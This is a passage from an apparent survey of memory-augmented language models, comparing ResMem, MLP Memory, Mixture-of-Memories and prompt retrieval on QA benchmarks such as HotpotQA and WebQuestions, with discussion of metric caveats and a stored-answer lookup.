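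The open-domain loss is partly due to answer length. Prompt retrieval could generate up to 64 tokens, while the other methods were limited to 12, and an answer with extra words fails exact match. More than half of the loss came from WebQuestions, where exact match fell from 16.88 to 7.48. But the perplexity of the correct open-domain answers fell from 11.11 to 10.02, so the passages made those answers more likely.

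The tie on multi-hop questions also depends on how well the search works. Han and colleagues used a word-overlap search for prompt retrieval. In a 2025 test with the same base model and a search by meaning, Wei and colleagues had found a gain of almost 9 points on HotpotQA, far more than any of these memories achieved. F1 also gives partial credit for inexact answers. Light fine-tuning with LoRA raised multi-hop F1 by 1.85 points without raising exact match, which suggests that part of such a gain comes from the wording of answers. ResMem raised exact match by 1.39 points, so it did produce some additional correct answers.

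HotpotQA scores alone can't show whether ResMem combines facts. The teacher may have processed the relevant passages together during training, or the memory may have made one of the needed facts easier to recall. Han and colleagues note that the memory takes one context vector as input and changes only the output logits, so the base model's intermediate layers never use what the teacher gained from the passages. This limit resembles the objection of 2021, and Han and colleagues suggest memories that connect to several layers as the next step.

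### Choosing a memory for each token

A fixed mixing weight might be limiting these systems, since the base model can predict most tokens without help. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) combines the base model with two memories, one that reads a context vector and one that reads the tokens. A small network sets the three weights at each token, based on how uncertain the base model is and how much the memories' predictions differ from its own.

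The system also has a writable store of questions and answers. For each new question, it finds the closest stored one, and a classifier determines whether to use the stored answer. If so, the system gives that answer a weight of 0.8, which guarantees that it copies the answer word for word.

With Mistral, the full system averaged 37.14 on the same five tests, compared with 36.06 for MLP Memory. But on HotpotQA it scored 23.01, compared with 24.14 for MLP Memory and 29.77 for prompt retrieval. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the HotpotQA score from 15.37 to 17.22, while prompt retrieval raised it to 16.26. Varying the weights by token therefore gave no consistent advantage on questions that require combining facts.

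The average also benefits from the store, which held questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues added 200 facts that each base model had got wrong and asked the same questions again. Accuracy rose from 0.5% to 100% with Llama and 99.5% with Mistral, and only one of 400 other answers changed. Adding facts this way is an effective way to update a system, but the test measures whether the system can find a stored answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation concentrates on knowledge questions.
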